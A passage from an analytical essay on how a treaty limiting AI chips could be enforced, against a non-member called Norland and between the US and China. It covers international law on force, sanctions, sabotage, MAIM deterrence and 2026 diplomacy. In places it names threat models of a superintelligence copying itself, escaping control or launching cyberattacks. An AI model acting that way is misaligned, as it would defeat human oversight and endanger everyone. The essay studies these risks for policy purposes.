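The coalition could offer Norland time on its monitored clusters and technical help, and cover a share of the treaty's costs, as MIRI suggests for poorer countries. International law does not prohibit a generous offer. Guaranteeing Norland access to as much computing as its whole cluster provides would take about 0.13% of the world's AI capacity. The hardware would cost $1.6 billion, while the 2026 war with Iran probably cost the United States more than sixty times as much.

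Offers of this kind have worked before. China and India joined the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals destroying the ozone layer, only after richer members agreed in 1990 to a fund that would help developing countries pay for substitutes.

Other governments might build clusters so that they can be paid to give them up. To avoid this, the coalition could offer the same terms to every country of similar income, including those with no AI chips.

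Norland might also accept inspectors without joining the treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet each lets the IAEA inspect specific nuclear facilities. A written agreement covering one data center would give the coalition most of what it needs and let Norland's government tell voters that it had not given in.

The coalition should keep any threat of bombing out of these talks. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if a state concluded it because of an unlawful threat or use of force. If Norland signed to avoid an airstrike, a later government could argue that the treaty had never bound Norland. Economic pressure does not void a treaty in this way, because the convention's negotiators left it out of Article 52 and condemned it in a separate declaration.

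### Cutting off chips, cloud access and expertise

If Norland refuses, members can stop selling it chips and computing time. States may generally choose their trading partners. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice found that the American trade embargo did not violate the customary ban on interfering in another state's affairs, but that it did break a commercial treaty between the two countries. Members would therefore need to check every trade agreement they have with Norland, including World Trade Organization rules, which allow some exceptions for national security.

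The Montreal Protocol used the same method, banning trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and by 2009 every UN member had joined. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would build on existing export controls to create a non-proliferation regime for advanced chips. Getting countries to join the Montreal Protocol was easier, though, because industry was developing substitutes for the controlled chemicals. Nobody can offer Norland a substitute for advanced AI, only access to the older models the AI treaty permits.

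Refusing to sell chips is much easier to justify than seizing them in transit. In December 2002, Spanish forces stopped a ship carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen. They could board it because it flew no flag, but the United States let the cargo go the next day, after concluding that no law forbade Yemen to receive it. A navy that found replacement chips on a ship bound for Norland would face the same problem, unless the country where the ship was registered agreed to the seizure or the Security Council had banned the trade.

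The MIRI draft also forbids members to fund, teach, equip or otherwise help prohibited research anywhere, and the ban would apply to their citizens abroad. A country may punish its own citizens for what they do in Norland, but it would have much less right to arrest a Norlandic engineer at one of its airports for work that was legal in Norland. MIRI wants researchers to know that they risk arrest even if they move to an outside state, but it also proposes to pay former AI developers to do safer research. The payments raise fewer legal problems, and they would make it more expensive for Norland to recruit these developers.

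### Sanctions, and what the Security Council can add

Members could next freeze Norlandic assets, refuse visas and restrict trade in goods unrelated to AI. A country that has suffered a legal wrong may suspend some of its own obligations in return, which lawyers call a countermeasure. Norland has committed no legal wrong by ignoring a treaty it never signed, so the coalition could not rely on this rule. It could take only steps that were already lawful, such as refusing visas, or that its agreements with Norland allowed.

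The Security Council can remove most of these limits. If it finds a "threat to the peace", it can impose sanctions that every UN member must apply. It can make this finding without an armed attack or even a hostile act. In 2014 it declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security. Scher and colleagues cite the sanctions the Council imposed on North Korea in 2006, three years after North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

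Norland would probably feel such sanctions within weeks, but it could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 58 days. The coalition could save time if the Council agreed in advance on sanctions that would take effect when any state refused an inspection. Russia might not accept automatic sanctions, since it would give up the chance to veto each case.

### Sabotage

How the law treats sabotage depends on what the saboteurs do. Bribing an engineer to leave is an unfriendly act. Breaking into the cluster to delete saved copies of a model interferes with Norland's affairs, although governments disagree about how the rules on sovereignty apply to computer networks. Using code to burn out the power supplies causes physical damage, which most lawyers would call a use of force.

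The Tallinn Manual, a widely used guide to the law of cyber warfare written for a NATO-affiliated centre in Estonia, reports that its experts agreed that Stuxnet, the worm that broke Iran's centrifuges, was a use of force. They were divided on whether it was serious enough to be an armed attack. If a similar operation by the coalition counted as an armed attack, Norland would have the right to defend itself with force.

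Secrecy lets governments avoid defending the legality of their actions, as the makers of Stuxnet have done. The MIRI draft requires a public statement, which would make that defense harder to avoid.

### The ban on starting a war

*You're Gonna Need a Bigger Boat* (Koplow, 2016), an article on enforcing nuclear disarmament, sets out the orthodox law on force. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against another state's territory or political independence. The rule protects dictatorships and heavily armed states as well as peaceful democracies. The Charter allows only two exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, and a state can defend itself under Article 51 "if an armed attack occurs".

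A Security Council vote would make the strike on Norland lawful. Without one, the coalition would have to rely on self-defence. The MIRI draft does so, citing Article 51 and adding that the scale and speed of the danger may require states to act pre-emptively.

The UN Charter also restricts threats of force. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that a state may not threaten force it would have no right to use. If the strike would be illegal, so would the public warning that Yudkowsky wants, although the warning might save lives.

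An article in Just Security on AI and existing law notes that the ban on force applies to every weapon, whatever its technology, and that lawyers can interpret old rules to cover new developments. The coalition's lawyers could use this to argue that self-defence should cover new dangers. But the article does not treat AI as a weapon, because people can use it for good or ill, and Norland's lawyers could use that to argue that a data center is not an attack.

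### Testing the claim of self-defence

In this example, Norland does not plan to attack anyone. If it lost control of a superintelligence, its own people would probably die with everyone else, which looks more like an accident than an armed attack. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 and spread fallout across Europe, no government claimed that the Soviet Union had attacked it. The coalition would have to persuade others that an uncontrolled AI counts as an attacker, or that Norland intended to use a controlled one against them.

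Even then, the attack would have to be imminent. The usual test comes from the 1837 *Caroline* case, in which a force loyal to Britain crossed into New York and burned an American steamboat that was supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Some lawyers reject self-defence even against an imminent attack, because Article 51 mentions only an attack that occurs. Koplow explains that self-defence is not available if the danger is still speculative or negotiation is still possible. A training run that needs 58 days leaves time to deliberate and negotiate.

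Supporters of a broader reading would ask whether the coalition would get another chance to act. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former chief legal adviser to Britain's Foreign Office, proposed that governments consider how likely an attack is, how much harm it would do, and whether they are likely to get a later chance to stop it. He was writing about attacks by armed groups, but his approach fits superintelligence well. If the finished model could copy itself and escape, the last chance to act might come weeks before any harm was visible.

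The strike must also be necessary. The coalition would have to show that peaceful measures had failed or would take too long, and that bombing would help. If Norland had offered to admit inspectors from a neutral country and the coalition had insisted on American ones, the coalition's claim of necessity would fail.

Proportionality is the easiest test for the coalition to meet. Here it limits force to what is needed to end the danger. A night raid on the cluster's cooling equipment and substation might qualify, while an attempt to overthrow Norland's government would not. But air forces usually attack radars and missile batteries before approaching a defended target, so a small raid could grow into a larger campaign.

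| What the coalition knows | Self-defence on the narrow reading | Self-defence on the broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Norland has 50,000 chips and refuses inspection | No | No |
| Norland has trained a model above 10²⁴ FLOP | No | Very weak, because the limit includes a safety margin |
| Strong evidence that an uncontrollable system is weeks away | No, unless an attack is about to follow | Arguable, if nothing else could stop it |
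| Norland is about to use a model to attack another country | Yes, if the attack is imminent | Yes |

The narrow reading has more support among governments. The Non-Aligned Movement, which has about 120 members, has repeatedly opposed broader readings of Article 51. In 2004 a panel of senior figures appointed by the UN secretary-general accepted that states could respond to an imminent attack, but said they should take more distant threats to the Security Council. It reasoned that allowing one country to strike early on its own judgment would mean allowing every country to do so.

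That danger is real for AI. Before the treaty, the Colossus 2 site in Memphis had more than twenty times as much computing power as Norland's cluster. If a large training run justifies self-defence, Norland would have had a better claim to bomb Memphis then than the coalition has to bomb Norland now.

The coalition would also have to prove its case. After the United States attacked Iranian oil platforms in 1987 and 1988, it claimed self-defense before the International Court of Justice. The Court found the evidence that Iran had laid a mine that damaged an American warship highly suggestive but not conclusive, and rejected the claim. The coalition may be unable to get any stronger evidence about a closed data center.

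The law of state responsibility has a separate plea of necessity, which can excuse a state that breaks a rule to escape a grave and imminent danger. It cannot excuse a breach of the most basic rules, and most lawyers count the ban on aggression among these. A government convinced that Norland was about to kill everyone might strike anyway. Under current law it would probably be acting illegally in every case in the table except the last, and would have to hope other states forgave it.

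### Koplow's way around the veto

Koplow worried about a similar gap in a future ban on nuclear weapons. States would give up their last bombs only if someone could punish a state that cheated, but a permanent member of the Security Council could veto action against itself or an ally. Koplow writes that if a few states then attacked the cheater on their own, they would be acting illegally, even if most parties to the treaty approved.

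Koplow's solution is a new body that no single state can block. Parties to the disarmament treaty would agree in advance that this body could authorise force against any of them if a large majority of all members, or of an executive council, voted for it. Two rules of international law could prevent this. Under Article 103 of the Charter, a state's duties under the Charter override those under any other treaty. A treaty is also void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states cannot agree to set it aside. Koplow answers that states may accept limits on their sovereignty that others could not impose on them. He calls it a close case but concludes that such a body would be lawful.

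If he is right, a chip treaty could authorise force against its own members. The MIRI draft lets one government strike on its own judgment and gives each of its council's two members a veto, so it would need changes to fit his plan.

The plan does not help against Norland, because Koplow's argument depends on consent and Norland has not consented. Members' promises not to treat a strike as aggression do not bind Norland either. The coalition would still need Security Council authorization. If a veto blocked that, the coalition could ask the UN General Assembly to meet in emergency session. Most lawyers think the Assembly can only recommend measures and cannot make an illegal strike legal, but a large majority in favour would show that countries other than the United States and China also feared Norland's project.

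### Two powers writing rules for everyone

A war can be illegal and still win wide approval. In 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia to stop attacks on civilians in Kosovo, without the Security Council's permission. An independent commission called the campaign illegal but legitimate. Conversely, the Security Council could lawfully order Norland to give up its chips while most of the world saw the order as bullying.

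Norland could object that it would have little say even if it joined. Under the MIRI draft, the members of the executive council, initially the United States and China, can agree to amend the treaty for all parties, while other countries can only make recommendations. All members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, elect the council that runs it, as Wasil and colleagues note. If Norland joined and disliked a later amendment, it could leave only by giving up its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. Military data centers could also have lighter checks than commercial ones, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge might look unfair.

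The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how long a complaint of this kind can last. It lets five states keep nuclear weapons in return for a promise to negotiate towards disarmament, while every other member gives them up. Indian officials called this "nuclear apartheid". India tested weapons in 1974 and 1998, and in 2008 the main supplier countries exempted it from their ban on nuclear trade with states that do not accept full inspections. A government in Norland might conclude that a state gets better terms if it stays outside a treaty long enough.

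Scher and colleagues credit the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with keeping the number of nuclear states lower than it might have been, but note that India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea still acquired nuclear weapons. They say even one such failure would be too many under an AI treaty. An AI treaty would therefore have to be stricter with outsiders than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which many of them already considered unjust.

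Proponents have a good reply on substance, since their treaty would also forbid the United States and China to build superintelligence, so no privileged group would keep the dangerous technology. They add that a small council can respond quickly and admit other countries, and that all members would attend a review conference every three years. However, the two powers would still own most of the permitted chips, and the existing council would decide whom to admit.

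A broader institution might persuade more outsiders. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, discusses China's July 2025 proposal for a global AI organisation and argues that AI needs its own institution, as nuclear energy did. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* considers the more radical option of an international monopoly on developing advanced AI. This would need less intrusive monitoring than limits on each country, but might erode national sovereignty. The paper finds no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute, which is a reason to doubt that the two leading powers would accept the rules they write for Norland.

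### Disputed evidence and pretexts

*International Agreements on AI Safety* records that experts disagree about the danger, so Norland's government could refuse inspection in good faith, on the advice of respected scientists. A strike would kill people over a scientific disagreement that the attacker had decided in its own favour.

Some people outside the coalition think the danger calls for new law. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, argue that warnings from technology companies' own leaders make international legal efforts urgent. Those warnings carry some weight because the leaders who gave them profit from AI. But Norland could answer that the same companies kept building, which suggests they either did not believe their own warnings or thought the risk worth taking.

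Lawyers could at least clarify the rules before a crisis. Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI* describes how Koh and other experts responded to stalled negotiations on cyber operations during the COVID-19 pandemic by publishing statements on how existing law applied, each with more than 100 signatures. A similar statement could set out when a training run counts as a threat to the peace and what evidence the Security Council should see. It would not be binding, but a government that ignored it would have to explain why.

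Evidence is also easier to trust when the accuser does not control it. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that frontier AI development can be constrained in ways that can be verified, reported and independently audited. Norland might accept auditors from countries with no large AI companies, and their report would be more convincing than an American or Chinese intelligence briefing. If Norland refused them too, neutral governments would have more reason to suspect it.

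Coalition members could also use the treaty as a pretext for protecting their own companies. MIRI proposes to ban imports of AI services from outside countries, partly because those services might undercut companies that comply. The ban would protect the treaty but also shield those companies from competition, and Norland could not easily tell which was the main purpose. The draft limits the aims of force but has no similar rule against using trade measures to help members' own companies. The coalition could add one and lift the import ban for any outside company that passed an audit.

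### Watching researchers and chip owners at home

The treaty would also give governments new powers over their own citizens. Scher and colleagues propose finding existing chips through mandatory reporting, police work, intelligence and monitoring of electricity use. Few individuals own more than sixteen H100s, so most chip owners under investigation would be companies, universities and public bodies.

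The research ban would affect more people. Scher and colleagues estimate that 70,000 people attend top AI conferences and that about a million work for the main hardware companies. If a screening program covered all 70,000 conference-goers and wrongly flagged 1% of them, it would cast suspicion on 700 innocent people. That is probably more than the number of people critical to frontier AI, which Scher and colleagues estimate to be in the hundreds.

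Governments have restricted research before. Since 1946, American law has treated much information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it is written down, even when a private citizen writes it. In 1979 the US government sued *The Progressive*, a magazine, to stop it publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the law violated free speech. A research ban could hold back something as useful as strong encryption, which now protects ordinary online payments. The United States used its arms-export rules to limit the spread of strong encryption until 1996.

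Scher and colleagues reply that the race to superintelligence is the greater threat to freedom. They say that on the present course, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology ever made, with little public oversight. They propose to limit abuse through narrow powers, shared international control and public reporting. Their comparison is persuasive to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but to anyone else the treaty means more surveillance now to guard against a danger that may never arrive.

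The draft's safeguards for researchers would work better in some countries than in others. It lets a researcher's own government observe interviews by American and Chinese officials, to make sure the interviewers behave properly. This could protect the researcher from foreign pressure in a democracy, but in a police state the observer could be the person the researcher most fears, and few people would reveal a secret project in front of such an observer. The draft also allows anonymous reports and offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families, but a researcher whose government has taken away their passport could not easily leave to claim it.

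## The United States and China: enforcing limits on a nuclear power

If a coalition bombed Norland's cluster, Norland could do little more than protest. The United States or China could respond to a similar attack on its own clusters with nuclear weapons, and each can veto any Security Council resolution against itself. They are also the two countries best able to break a chip treaty, because together they have most of the world's AI chips.

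A great power has considered attacking a nuclear-armed rival's weapons program before. In August 1969, during border clashes with China, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear facilities. The Soviet Union never carried out such an attack, even though China had tested its first bomb only five years earlier and had few ways to hit back.

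Nuclear powers sometimes suffer conventional attacks without responding with nuclear weapons. In May 2025 India fired missiles at air bases in Pakistan, and the fighting ended after four days without either side using a nuclear weapon. Ukraine has repeatedly hit bases deep inside Russia. A strike on a single data center might stay limited too, but the stakes would be higher than they were for those air bases if the country attacked believed the data center might decide which country dominated the world. Yudkowsky would accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to stop a large training run, and a president would have to reach the same conclusion within days.

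The risk of nuclear retaliation is also uneven. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, while the United States has made no such promise. On paper, China would therefore risk more by bombing a data center in Tennessee than the United States would by bombing one in Inner Mongolia.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how nuclear powers might restrain each other without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

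They expect that a state with the only superintelligence could develop weapons no rival could resist, or could lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Rivals could not rely on a promise to use it peacefully, so they would sabotage the project. States that seek an AI monopoly therefore "must assume competitors will maim their project before it nears completion", which gives them less reason to start.

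Under MAIM, a state attacks first to stop a rival's AI project, whereas under mutual assured destruction it retaliates after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, therefore consider the American campaign against Iran's nuclear program a closer comparison than the Cold War standoff. They add that the threat works even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage, because the project fails either way.

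Hendrycks and colleagues order the possible attacks by severity. A state would begin with spying and covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run. It could move on to open cyberattacks, then to missile strikes on data centers, and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the other side a chance to back down. They also recommend letting rivals inspect large data centers and building them far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

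In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney complain that the theory mixes a prediction about what states will do with advice about what they should do. A defender replied in the comments that it contains both. The prediction is that states can cripple each other's large AI projects and will want to. The advice is to keep those projects vulnerable to attack, even if technology makes them easier to protect.

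### Red lines and visibility

AI improves a little at a time, so its progress is harder to recognize than a nuclear launch. Wildeford and Delaney ask at what point in America's progress China should decide that the next step is worth a war. A government can exploit this uncertainty by taking many small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack.

Hendrycks's main answer is to draw the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. He expects a recursion to take months, long enough for a rival to notice and disrupt it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this is about the last moment when anyone could react, and that a recursion might go too fast to disrupt. The line is also hard to see because companies are handing research over to AI gradually, and no single event will mark when humans stop contributing.

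Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can work without a precise line. American generals have hinted that a devastating cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how devastating, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Laws also rely on vague words such as "reasonable". Neither example is very reassuring. Rivals have had little to gain from blacking out the United States in peacetime, and vague laws work because courts eventually decide what the words mean, which no court could do for Washington and Beijing.

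Even if the limit is clear, a government must be able to detect when a rival exceeds it. Satellites can find a large data center, but they can't show how capable the model inside is, which even developers often fail to predict. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out its threat.

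### Dispersal, delay and escalation

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier AI is easy to sabotage today. It needs huge buildings, which give off so much heat that they can't easily be hidden underground. Most laboratories have lax security, and only a few factories supply the chips. Protecting all of this would take years and slow a developer down.

Critics expect developers to protect their projects anyway, by spreading training over many sites or building in bunkers. Better protection could also make the standoff more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only missiles could still threaten them. A government would then have to choose between doing nothing and committing an open act of war.

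Sabotage may also achieve too little. MIRI reports that in two series of war games the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly. The author had yet to see a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even missile strikes stopped development altogether. These were only games, but the results are consistent with Iran's quick recovery from Stuxnet.

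Hendrycks and Khoja accept that sabotage might only slow a determined rival. They think sabotage would still help, because the rival would have to spend money on protection, and a rival that hardened its sites and refused all talks would reveal its intentions. They want MAIM to hold for some years, until governments can agree on something easier to verify.

The most serious objection is that sabotage could start a war. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear policy allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might decide to risk American domination rather than a nuclear war, and the United States might guess this. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without their theory. They are right that frightened governments might attack in any case. But they advise governments to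 treat attacks on data centers as normal, which could make a mistaken attack more likely.

### What a treaty would add

A treaty could supply much of what Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) lacks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants the red line drawn much earlier, when advanced chips are manufactured or concentrated in large data centers, because outsiders can monitor these activities more easily than a model's abilities. A treaty limit on chip clusters would draw such a line. Both sides would also consent to inspections, so neither would need to threaten the other to get them.

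| What MAIM needs | How a treaty could help | How a treaty could get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| A clear red line | Sets limits in FLOP and numbers of chips | Invites states to go right up to the limit |
| Knowledge of the rival's project | Requires declarations and inspections | May push forbidden work into hidden sites |
| Projects that rivals can disrupt | Can keep chips in a few known places and ban bunkers | Could leave owners exposed to attack by others |
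| A believable response | Gives governments agreed grounds to act | Adds meetings and votes before anyone acts |
| Limited retaliation | Defines which attacks members should tolerate | May tempt an attacker to count on a promise that fails |

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two missile defence sites each, and later to one. Both sides left their cities exposed so that neither would be tempted to strike first. An AI treaty could likewise keep large data centers vulnerable by forbidding air defences and deep bunkers. Owners would be harder to persuade now that Iran has shown how easily a drone can shut down a data center, and undefended sites would be open to attack by terrorists as well as by other treaty members.

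Hendrycks and Khoja see no conflict between their theory and a treaty. They say that the more stable forms of MAIM include verification and enforcement, and that wary rivals would not accept a halt without a way to detect and stop violations. They disagree with MIRI mostly about timing. Hendrycks and Khoja would let development continue and threaten only the most dangerous projects, while MIRI would stop development well before anyone could start such a project.

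### When a threat is strong enough

A simple calculation shows what a threat has to achieve. Let *G* be what a government gains if it completes a violation undisturbed, and *C* what it loses if others stop it, both compared with obeying the treaty. Let *p* be the chance that others detect the violation in time, and *q* the chance that they then respond effectively. The expected value of cheating is:

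(1 − *pq*) × *G* − *pq* × *C*

Cheating does not pay if this is negative, which means:

*pq* > *G* ÷ (*G* + *C*)

Suppose *G* is 100 and *C* is 150. Then *pq* must exceed 0.4, so if the chance of detection is 0.8, the chance of an effective response must exceed 0.5. These numbers are invented, but changing them shows when a threat fails.

| Situation | *G* | *C* | *p* | *q* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
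| Starting example | 100 | 150 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| The cluster is harder to find | 100 | 150 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Being stopped costs only some chips and time | 100 | 25 | 0.8 | 1, so no response is enough |
| The winner expects to dominate the world | 1,000 | 150 | 0.8 | 1.09, so no response is enough |
| The same prize, with a far heavier penalty | 1,000 | 1,500 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

A small *C* is a problem for MAIM in particular. Iskander Rehman and colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that a state loses about as much by halting its own program as by having a rival sabotage it, since either way it ends up without the program. If so, a government risks little by trying to build superintelligence. If its program is sabotaged, it loses the chips and the money, but it would not have had superintelligence under the treaty either.

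If the prize is large enough, only a higher penalty can restore deterrence. MIRI distinguishes denial, which makes the forbidden project fail, from punishment, which makes the government regret the project for other reasons. Denial is usually less likely to escalate. If sabotage cannot guarantee failure, the deterring state has to threaten something else the violator values, such as its ports or its army, and that brings both countries closer to war.

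A treaty can raise *C* more safely by giving members something to lose. If being caught meant losing access to foreign chips, a tariff agreement and the inspections that reassure it about American clusters, China would lose far more than one data center. Such penalties also raise *q*, because a government is more likely to cancel a trade deal than to bomb a nuclear power.

The ladder of responses can also help. Suppose the other side would almost certainly (0.9) try a cyberattack, but that it would work only 40% of the time. Suppose a missile strike would work 90% of the time, but the other side would dare to launch one only 40% of the time. Each option alone has a 36% chance of stopping the project, which is less than the 50% required in the starting example. If the strike follows whenever the cyberattack does not stop the project, the combined chance is:

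0.36 + 0.64 × 0.36 = 0.59

The two steps together deter a violation that neither would deter alone. This works only if the project lasts long enough for both, and if a failed cyberattack does not lead the owner to move the chips or prepare its air defences.

All these calculations depend on what the violator's leaders believe. If they think the other side is bluffing, they will act as if *q* were close to zero, even if the other side has firm plans to act.

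### When leaders fear their own project

No threat is necessary if the leaders expect superintelligence to harm the country that builds it. Suppose a government values a superintelligence it controls at 100 and one that escapes its control at −1,000, and let *h* be the chance of losing control. The value of completing the project undisturbed is then:

*G* = (1 − *h*) × 100 − *h* × 1,000

When *h* is above about 9%, *G* is negative, and the government would rather not finish the project even if nobody could detect or punish it. A leader who believed in even a 10% chance of disaster, and cared about it this much, would not need to be threatened with a missile strike on a data center. This is why Yudkowsky's supporters put so much effort into persuading leaders of the danger.

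However, this assumes that nobody else will build superintelligence. If China's leaders expect the United States to build it anyway, staying out leaves China exposed to an American disaster and guarantees that China will not win if things go well. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models this situation and finds that the size of the possible disaster does not affect the point at which a state decides to go ahead.

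The paper contrasts this with a nuclear first strike. Let *π* be the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, *D* the damage from retaliation if it does not, and *I* the cost of the attack. The prize that would make a strike worthwhile is:

(*I* + (1 − *π*) × *D*) ÷ *π*

With *π* at 0.5, *I* at 10 and *D* at 1,000, the prize would have to exceed 1,020, or 2,020 if *D* doubles. A more destructive nuclear war therefore makes a first strike less attractive, because an attacker can avoid the damage by waiting, which is not possible in the model of the AI race.

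Fear of superintelligence can keep two countries from building it only if each can see that the other has stopped. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes the work of researchers who call this a trust dilemma. Each side prefers that both hold back, and races only because it doubts the other. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. Inspections can solve a trust dilemma without any punishment, but in a prisoner's dilemma they only help each side decide when to punish the other.

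Leaders may not agree on which of these situations they are in. If the US government thinks the danger is 20% and the Chinese government thinks it is 2%, inspections would satisfy the Americans, but the Chinese would still need a reason to comply.

### Reciprocity in US-Soviet arms control

The United States and the Soviet Union never bombed each other to enforce an arms treaty. Each relied mainly on the other knowing that cheating would lead both to start building weapons again.

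The informal pause in nuclear testing that began in 1958 is a warning about this method. The Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume testing, and tested a bomb on September 1. The United States followed with a small underground test two weeks later, but did not resume testing in the atmosphere until April 1962. The Soviet Union had prepared in secret, and by early November 1961 it had carried out more than fifty tests, including the largest nuclear explosion in history.

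Reciprocity worked better in the case of a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. American satellites spotted it in 1983, and its location violated the ABM Treaty. The Soviet government claimed it was for tracking objects in space. The United States kept to the treaty but refused to conclude a new agreement on long-range weapons while the radar stood. The Soviet government did not agree to dismantle the radar until 1989, after a change of leadership. Its foreign minister admitted the violation the same year.

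The 1987 treaty banning medium-range land-based missiles did not last, although the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under it. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile. It failed to change Russia's behaviour over the next five years and left the treaty on August 2, 2019. Sixteen days later it tested a missile that the treaty would have forbidden.

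These delays were tolerable because no single violation could decide a war. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union each had thousands of warheads, many of them on submarines that the other could not find. A cheater with a hundred extra missiles would still have faced destruction if it attacked, so the other side had years to complain, negotiate and build more missiles of its own.

China has less experience of such bargains. It has never accepted a limit on the number of its nuclear weapons, and argues that the United States and Russia should reduce theirs first. A small arsenal also depends more on secrecy, because an enemy who knew where every missile was might be able to destroy them all. China could make a similar argument about inspections of its AI clusters, which are far fewer than America's.

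### If the first to finish wins

Suppose the United States and China each keep a million H100s in monitored data centers, and one expels the inspectors and begins a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. At 40% utilisation, the run finishes on day 29. If the other country needs ten days to decide and prepare, it finishes a similar run on day 39.

A ten-day lead would mean almost nothing with nuclear weapons, but with AI its importance depends on what the model can do in that time. The lead would hardly matter if the model were only somewhat better at writing software, but it might decide the contest if thousands of copies could quickly improve themselves or disable the rival's data centers. Responding to a violation in kind would then start a race with the violator already ahead.

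Smaller clusters would give diplomats more time, though they would not shorten the violator's lead. With 100,000 chips each, the violator would finish on day 290 and its rival on day 300. The cheated government would have 280 days after making its decision, instead of 19, to negotiate, impose sanctions or sabotage the run. This extra time is probably the best argument for limiting how many chips the two powers may keep, even if both sides trust the inspectors.

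The two powers are also far from equal. American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, while China has about a tenth. If the United States kept seven million H100s and China one million, and if speed rose in proportion to the number of chips, the results would be very different:

| Who cheats | Cheater finishes | Other side finishes, after a ten-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| China | Day 29 | Day 14 |
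| United States | Day 4 | Day 39 |

The American threat to resume training would be strong, because the United States could overtake a Chinese violator. The same threat from China would have almost no deterrent effect, since an American training run would be over before China had decided how to respond. China would therefore have good reason to demand equal limits or to keep its ability to sabotage American data centers. For each country's threat to deter the other, the United States would have to give up most of its lead, which is the concession its politicians would find hardest to defend.

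### What Washington and Beijing were saying in late 2026

The US and Chinese governments are talking about AI, but not about limiting it. According to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), President Trump and President Xi discussed AI regulation at a summit in May. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that officials held the first AI dialogue of Trump's presidency in September, as part of their regular trade talks.

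At a meeting in Manhattan on September 20, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the United States and China warn each other about serious AI incidents. The talks left out chip export controls (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Two days later, Trump rejected international regulation of AI in a speech to the United Nations General Assembly and announced that his government would call the technology "super intelligence" (Digital Journal, *Trump rejects international regulation of AI*, 2026).

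Trump and Xi nevertheless approved the warning channel at their Washington summit that week and agreed to a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the Chinese one calls the technology AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reported China's description of the dialogue as an "important pathway" for advancing AI.

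A warning channel would be useful under either MAIM or a treaty. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous and nine years before they agreed to limit their long-range missiles. An AI channel could let one government explain that a cyberattack came from a runaway model and not from its army. But by mid-November neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

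Bessent said on November 10 that the dialogue would also cover human oversight and how to assess advanced models before release (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026)). Shared assessment methods could eventually help governments agree on which models are dangerous, a question any treaty limit depends on.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19, at a summit of Asia-Pacific countries. Trump told the summit that AI's risks had to be managed carefully but that Washington would resist measures that stifled AI's development, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). Xi called for the two countries to address security risks together and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

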